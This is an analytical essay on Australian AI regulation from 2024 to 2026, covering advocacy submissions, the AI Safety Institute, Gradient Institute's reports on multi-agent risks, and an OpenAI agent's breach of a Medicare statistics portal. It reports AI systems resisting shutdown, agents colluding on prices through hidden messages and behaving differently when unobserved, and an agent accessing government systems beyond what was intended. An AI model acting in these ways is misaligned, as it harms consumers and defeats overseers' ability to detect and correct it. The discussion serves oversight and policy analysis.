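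A rare catastrophe fits best under the factor for the economy, society and democracy, but it also fits under the factors for health and safety and for harm to groups. HTI worded all three in terms of the "risk" of an adverse impact, so an unlikely event can count. The human rights factor is less suitable, even though human rights are central to HTI's approach, because it refers to the "likely impact" on rights. A disaster that kills many people concerns the right to life, but a very improbable disaster is not a likely impact, a problem that better drafting could fix.

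It is harder to know how to combine severity and likelihood, which HTI put in one factor without weights. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to an event that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is ten, which would justify strict rules for most products. But an assessor who considers only the most likely outcome would expect no deaths, and might call the model low risk after counting its benefits. HTI did not settle which approach is right. If the right to life is absolute, it is not clear that the benefits should count at all. HTI also left out whether the harm would be irreversible, which the 2023 discussion paper had included and which matters a great deal for existential risk.

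The matrix's results would depend on who used it. A firm that builds a recipe app on the model would assess the app and reasonably find little danger. Only the developer could assess the model as a whole, but it would have to estimate unknown probabilities and would have a financial interest in low estimates.

The government's proposal to treat GPAI models as high risk from the start would avoid many of these problems. When the government asked whether it should do so, Farthing and colleagues replied in two sentences that HTI did not yet have a "concluded view" and looked forward to discussing the matter with the government and "leading experts, like Gradient Institute". This is an unusually direct case of one of these organisations relying on another's expertise. Gradient had warned in 2023 that the government was overlooking the dangers of frontier models, so HTI was referring officials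 to people who took those dangers seriously, though it did not endorse their conclusions. Gradient announced in September 2024 that it would make its own submission on the guardrails, but it is unclear whether it did.

### HTI on the "kill switch"

HTI came closest to discussing loss of control when it considered how organisations should retire AI systems. It wanted an extra guardrail requiring a plan for retiring them safely, including what happens to the data, the users and any other systems that depend on the AI. The plan might also include a "kill switch", an emergency procedure for turning off a system causing, or likely to cause, extreme harm on a large scale. Ed Husic, the minister, had raised the idea of a kill switch after the proposals came out. HTI acknowledged that an advanced system might obstruct people who tried to stop it.

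There were two recent precedents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers had promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold, though HTI noted that nobody had made clear what the threshold should be. A Californian bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but the governor vetoed it four days before HTI's submission.

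HTI had doubts about requiring a kill switch. It reasoned that people would need one only if they had already let a system become so dangerous that no other safeguard worked. It thought the best approach was probably rigorous testing and outside oversight from the beginning, along with systems that continually check themselves for faults. It recommended that the government think further about whether to require a switch.

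Earlier safeguards are preferable when they work, but that is a weak argument against also having a switch, which is for cases where the tests missed something. Factories have emergency stop buttons even when their machines have good guards. A more serious difficulty is that a system might resist, so a switch could give false confidence unless developers test it against systems that try to get around it.

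### Good Ancestors and the developers

Good Ancestors was more concerned with the companies that build the most capable models. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary of its submission, the charity welcomed the government's attention to catastrophic harm and supported "meaningful obligations" on frontier developers. It thought a duty to identify and manage foreseeable risks could make a real difference at leading AI laboratories. It also wanted Australia to be "courageous" and write rules that would influence how companies behave elsewhere, an ambitious aim for a country that develops few of these models. The consultation was too short for the charity to coordinate a joint position for Australians for AI Safety.

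It objected mainly to a single set of guardrails for every model, system, developer and deployer, which it expected to produce too much regulation, too little, or both. For example, a small firm that adapts an existing model to answer customers' emails might face a costly conformity assessment, while the same ten guardrails might be too weak for a laboratory training the world's most capable model. The government had partly anticipated this, saying that the guardrails would need to fit the risks of each system and asking whether some general-purpose models needed different ones. HTI also wanted to divide the work, with developers doing the initial performance tests and deployers able to rely on them unless they significantly changed the model or used it for something else.

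The two organisations differed more clearly over liability and technology-neutral law. HTI's presumption would place liability first on the deployer. *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, Good Ancestors' summary of its submission from later in 2024, argued that developers should bear the cost of harm because Australian businesses often cannot understand or control the risks of the AI they use. Good Ancestors also doubted that technology-neutral law would protect consumers in practice, and thought that AI should meet safety expectations like those in aviation because an accident could be far worse than one with an ordinary product. HTI's rule is better for an injured customer, who needs someone in Australia to sue, while Good Ancestors' approach gives the company that can make the model safer more incentive to do so. A law could do both if deployers had a practical way to recover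 their losses from overseas developers.

Good Ancestors had already proposed a new public body, an AI Safety Institute, in *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, its evidence to a Senate inquiry that began in March 2024. The institute would evaluate advanced systems, drive research on the safety of frontier models and work with similar bodies overseas. The charity proposed it with misuse and loss of control in mind. HTI's submission on the guardrails mentioned a possible "AI Safety Commission", but as a source of advice for small businesses.

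The institute would also have been useful under HTI's approach. Anyone applying the matrix to a frontier model would need evidence of what the model can do and how often its safeguards fail. As a public body, the institute could collect this evidence without relying entirely on the developer's word. But it could not decide how much weight the law should give to a small chance of a very large disaster.

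## 2025 and 2026: the safety institute, the Medicare breach and the planned regulator

Before the federal election of May 2025, Australians for AI Safety asked the next government, in an open letter, to set up an Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI) and to progress an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The government had proposed such guardrails in 2024 but had not enacted them. The organisers chose demands they thought a government could realistically meet, and their website helped voters write to local candidates who had not stated a position. They also saw about a 40% chance that neither major party would win a majority, which would have let independents and small parties bargain over AI, but Labor won a comfortable majority.

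People could support the institute without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. Australia had signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. The campaign read the declaration as a commitment to create such a body, and counted Australia as the only signatory that had not done so. Sadler warned that breaking the commitment would set a dangerous precedent. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a book on existential risk, signed the letter, but his main argument was that without an institute Australia would have little say over systems that will affect it.

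### The National AI Plan

The government's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, granted the first demand but not the second. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the part of the Plan about risk, says that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI and leaves each regulator responsible for harms in its own field. The government dropped the ten guardrails. It said it would regulate further if necessary, and listed work already under way on privacy law, deepfakes, "nudify" apps and algorithmic bias.

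The AISI is part of DISR and covers both "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer trained it, and "downstream" harms to people from the model's use. It was to study upstream risks directly by testing models and publishing research. For downstream harms, it was to collect information for ministers and regulators, who would decide what to do. The Plan mentioned no power to make a developer hand over a model or delay a release.

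This appeared to match HTI's preference for technology-neutral law, but HTI had also wanted a search for gaps in the law, an independent commissioner and an AI Act. The Plan described the existing legal frameworks as "robust". Regulators were to report any gaps to the AISI, which was placed inside a department that also promotes the AI industry. A preference for technology-neutral law can support either reforming existing laws or leaving most of them alone, and apart from a few areas such as privacy, the Plan was closer to the second.

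Good Ancestors also had a mixed result. It got the safety institute it had proposed, but Treasury, in its review of consumer law, did not share the charity's doubts about technology-neutral rules. Treasury concluded that Australians have the same strong protections for AI products as for any others, and the government planned only minor clarifications. Some smaller items in the Plan were closer to the charity's interests, including a group of agencies working on synthetic biology and AI. The reactions of HTI and the campaign to the Plan are less clear than their earlier requests.

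The government kept to this approach well into 2026. In April, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) again treated existing law as the foundation and the AISI as one of the additions to it. In July, Carolino (2026) reported in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* that the government's priorities were consumer protection, a duty on online platforms to prevent harm to their users, privacy, workplace safety and a framework for automated decisions. Nearly all of these concern current harms, and HTI had worked on most of them. That month the government also announced an Office of AI and a set of "Australian Standards for AI". The main promises, as Gupta (2026) described them in *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules*, were to artists and about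 data centres. National AI rules were therefore on the way before anyone in government knew about the Medicare breach, but they had a different emphasis.

### Gradient Institute's reports on AI agents

Over the same period, DISR paid Gradient Institute for two reports on multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents interact. The first, from July 2025, covers agents that all belong to one organisation. Its premise is that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

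Gradient identified six ways such a group can fail. An unreliable agent's mistakes can cascade through the others. Agents can misinterpret one another's messages. Agents that run on the same model can fail together, which Gradient called monoculture collapse. Agents can also conform to a shared view when one of them should object, or misjudge what information another agent has or what it will do next. Finally, agents with partly conflicting goals, such as one for the sales team and one for the credit team, can each do their job well but together produce a bad result.

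Monoculture collapse is the easiest to quantify. Suppose an insurer has three agents check every claim, and each agent misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one error in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they run on the same model and have identical blind spots, the second and third checks add nothing, and the insurer misses one error in ten. An insurer assuming independence would think its process was a hundred times safer than it was. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still catch 90% of errors.

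Gradient recommended testing in stages. An organisation should start with simulations, where mistakes do no harm, and give the agents more contact with real customers and systems only as the evidence improves. It should also use several kinds of evidence, including benchmarks, observation of the agents at work and deliberate attempts to make them fail, because nobody understands language models well enough to rely on one kind alone.

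The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the second report, the AISI's first publication, on 10 August 2026. The report covers agents that interact across organisational boundaries, and the department's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) summarises it. Gradient sorted multi-agent systems by who can control the agents, because an organisation can inspect and correct its own agents but not anyone else's.

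| Who governs the agents | Example | What can go wrong | Possible controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Coding agents on a private codebase | A false belief spreads from agent to agent | Fixed message formats, a mix of models, a saved state to return to |
| Several organisations, under shared rules | A buyer's agent negotiating with a supplier's | Competing agents keep prices high | Shared monitoring, automatic halts |
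| Nobody | An agent dealing with strangers on the open web | One agent poses as many | Identity checks, or tight limits on one's own agent |

The false belief in the first row comes from a public experiment. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that a real list had existed and become corrupted. They all gave up their own work to recover it, although people repeatedly told them no list had ever existed.

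Price collusion is more serious because no one needs to order it. One shop's agent raises a price by a dollar, a rival's agent matches the rise instead of undercutting it, and both learn that this is profitable. Customers then pay too much, which is a current harm of the kind competition regulators already pursue. The agents might also coordinate through hidden messages. Gradient suggested checking for this by telling agents that nobody is watching and seeing whether they behave differently. Someone worried about loss of control would want the same test, because an AI system that behaves well only when observed is hard to correct.

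In its summary, the department writes in one place that none of the failures is entirely new and in another that "entirely new types of failure" emerge. The first claim is more convincing, because Gradient found human precedents for most of the failures, from fake product reviews to tacit price-fixing. Agents add speed and scale. Both reports give organisations a framework for working out what might fail and who could stop it. They do not measure how often agents fail, so they cannot establish whether collusion between agents is common or whether any of these failures could end in catastrophe.

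### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the public health insurance scheme. The government still did not know about this when the August report came out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent was researching medical spending and retrieved both public and non-public data, though OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or other personal information. The agent also accessed three other systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a news site's summary of the official documents and press reports.

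OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff there first saw the message about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the AISI nine days after the email.

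The breach is hard to classify as either a current harm or a loss of control. It did little harm, and the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, called its direct implications minor. There is no sign that the agent resisted being stopped, but nobody tried to stop it, because OpenAI took weeks to discover the breach. Still, the breach gave people who worry about loss of control a documented Australian case, which they had lacked, of an agent with an ordinary task breaking into a government system that its developer had not meant it to enter.

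### What the government announced

On 10 November, Albanese announced a regulator for AI safety, with power to impose "significant penalties". Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the law would cover all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development and use, identify and manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks, and keep up with new standards. The AISI would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Plan had created the AISI to test and advise, and its evaluations would now supply evidence for enforcement.

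The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review that it had ordered in September, but some only commit it to considering changes, such as mandatory reporting with deadlines and criminal law reform. One option for that reform is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Having one for AI would be useful because most serious crimes require intention, and prosecutors would struggle to show that OpenAI intended its agent to break into anything.

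The government withheld the review's findings, apparently for security reasons. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said they showed that Australia had very good cyber defences, but Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, had described gaps in both defences and oversight. Services Australia and the AISI helped conduct the review, so Marles's account would be more persuasive if outsiders could read the evidence.

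Parliament had begun its own inquiry in August, before the disclosure, through a joint select committee with members from both major parties. In October, the committee wrote to Albanese recommending that independent experts work inside the leading AI companies and report what they find, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting. The committee's final report followed in November. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* counted more than 40 recommendations, on subjects from copyright payments to a safety regulator. The committee supported bringing the training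 of advanced models to Australia, subject to conditions, as Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* noted. The government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027.

### Liability, reporting and the remaining gaps

None of HTI, Good Ancestors, Gradient Institute and CSIRO is known to have commented publicly on the breach or the planned regulator, and it is unclear what, if anything, they told the joint committee. Any comparison therefore has to apply their earlier proposals to these questions, and CSIRO had published no comparable position on liability. Toby Walsh, who had a role at Data61 when he joined the 2024 expert group, did comment, but there is no indication that he spoke for CSIRO. He wanted the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, arguing that the companies are too rich for fines to matter. The suggested offence would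 not achieve this by itself, because it targets the company.

In 2024, HTI and Good Ancestors disagreed about whether to hold the deployer or the developer liable first. In the Medicare case they would probably have named the same defendant, because OpenAI both built the agent and ran it. Their answers would differ if, for example, an Australian hospital group hired an overseas company's agent and that agent broke into a database. HTI would first presume the hospital group liable, whereas Good Ancestors would start with the developer, and the new offence would also apply first to the developer.

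HTI's rule would have been little help with the Medicare breach, because the breach seems to have caused no harm that a court could compensate. The planned regulator could penalise a company even if nobody had been harmed, which is probably the strongest reason for having one.

Neither approach solves a problem raised in Gradient's work. Two firms' agents may learn to keep prices high even if each firm has taken every reasonable step with its own agent. Gradient proposes that the firms agree on shared rules in advance, pool their monitoring data and halt the agents when suspicious patterns appear. This could work between regular trading partners, but it is much less likely to work among strangers on the open web, where, as Gradient recognised, most of the necessary infrastructure does not yet exist.

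The review suggested that reporting cover "misaligned behaviour" and cyber incidents involving agents. It also suggested protecting companies that disclose near misses, much as existing rules limit how agencies may use information that businesses volunteer about cyber attacks. This protection makes sense because a company that expects prosecution has a reason not to look too closely at its own logs. Kwon's support for reporting is welcome, but it is easy to give while the deadlines and penalties are undecided.

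A deadline would also have solved only part of the Medicare problem. The breach went unrecorded for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then waited at least 29 more before sending its email. A duty to report known incidents would shorten only the second delay. A regulator would have to require companies to monitor their agents while they run to shorten the first, and the proposed duty to maintain security controls might cover this if the legislation is specific enough. The news also took nine days to travel through the government, which is a matter for the government's own procedures. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the regulator and the AISI would find people able to test these models and investigate incidents.

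The planned duties would do little about most of the harms HTI has focused on. The supermarket in HTI's face-matching example is not a frontier AI company, nor is an employer whose software rejects applicants because of their accents. Even a broad duty to report misaligned behaviour would probably have missed Robodebt, because it worked as its designers intended. In cases like these, people would still depend on privacy, discrimination and consumer law, and on the framework for automated decisions that the government was considering in July.

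Good Ancestors would have less to criticise, since the new duties are aimed at frontier developers. The outcome is also close to the split between applications and frontier models that Gradient recommended in 2023. But in 2025 Good Ancestors' experts thought one of the most likely threats was that people would remove the safeguards from openly released models. Once a developer has released a model for download, it cannot report what other people do with their copies, and a regulator that can fine the developer has no practical way to recall those copies.
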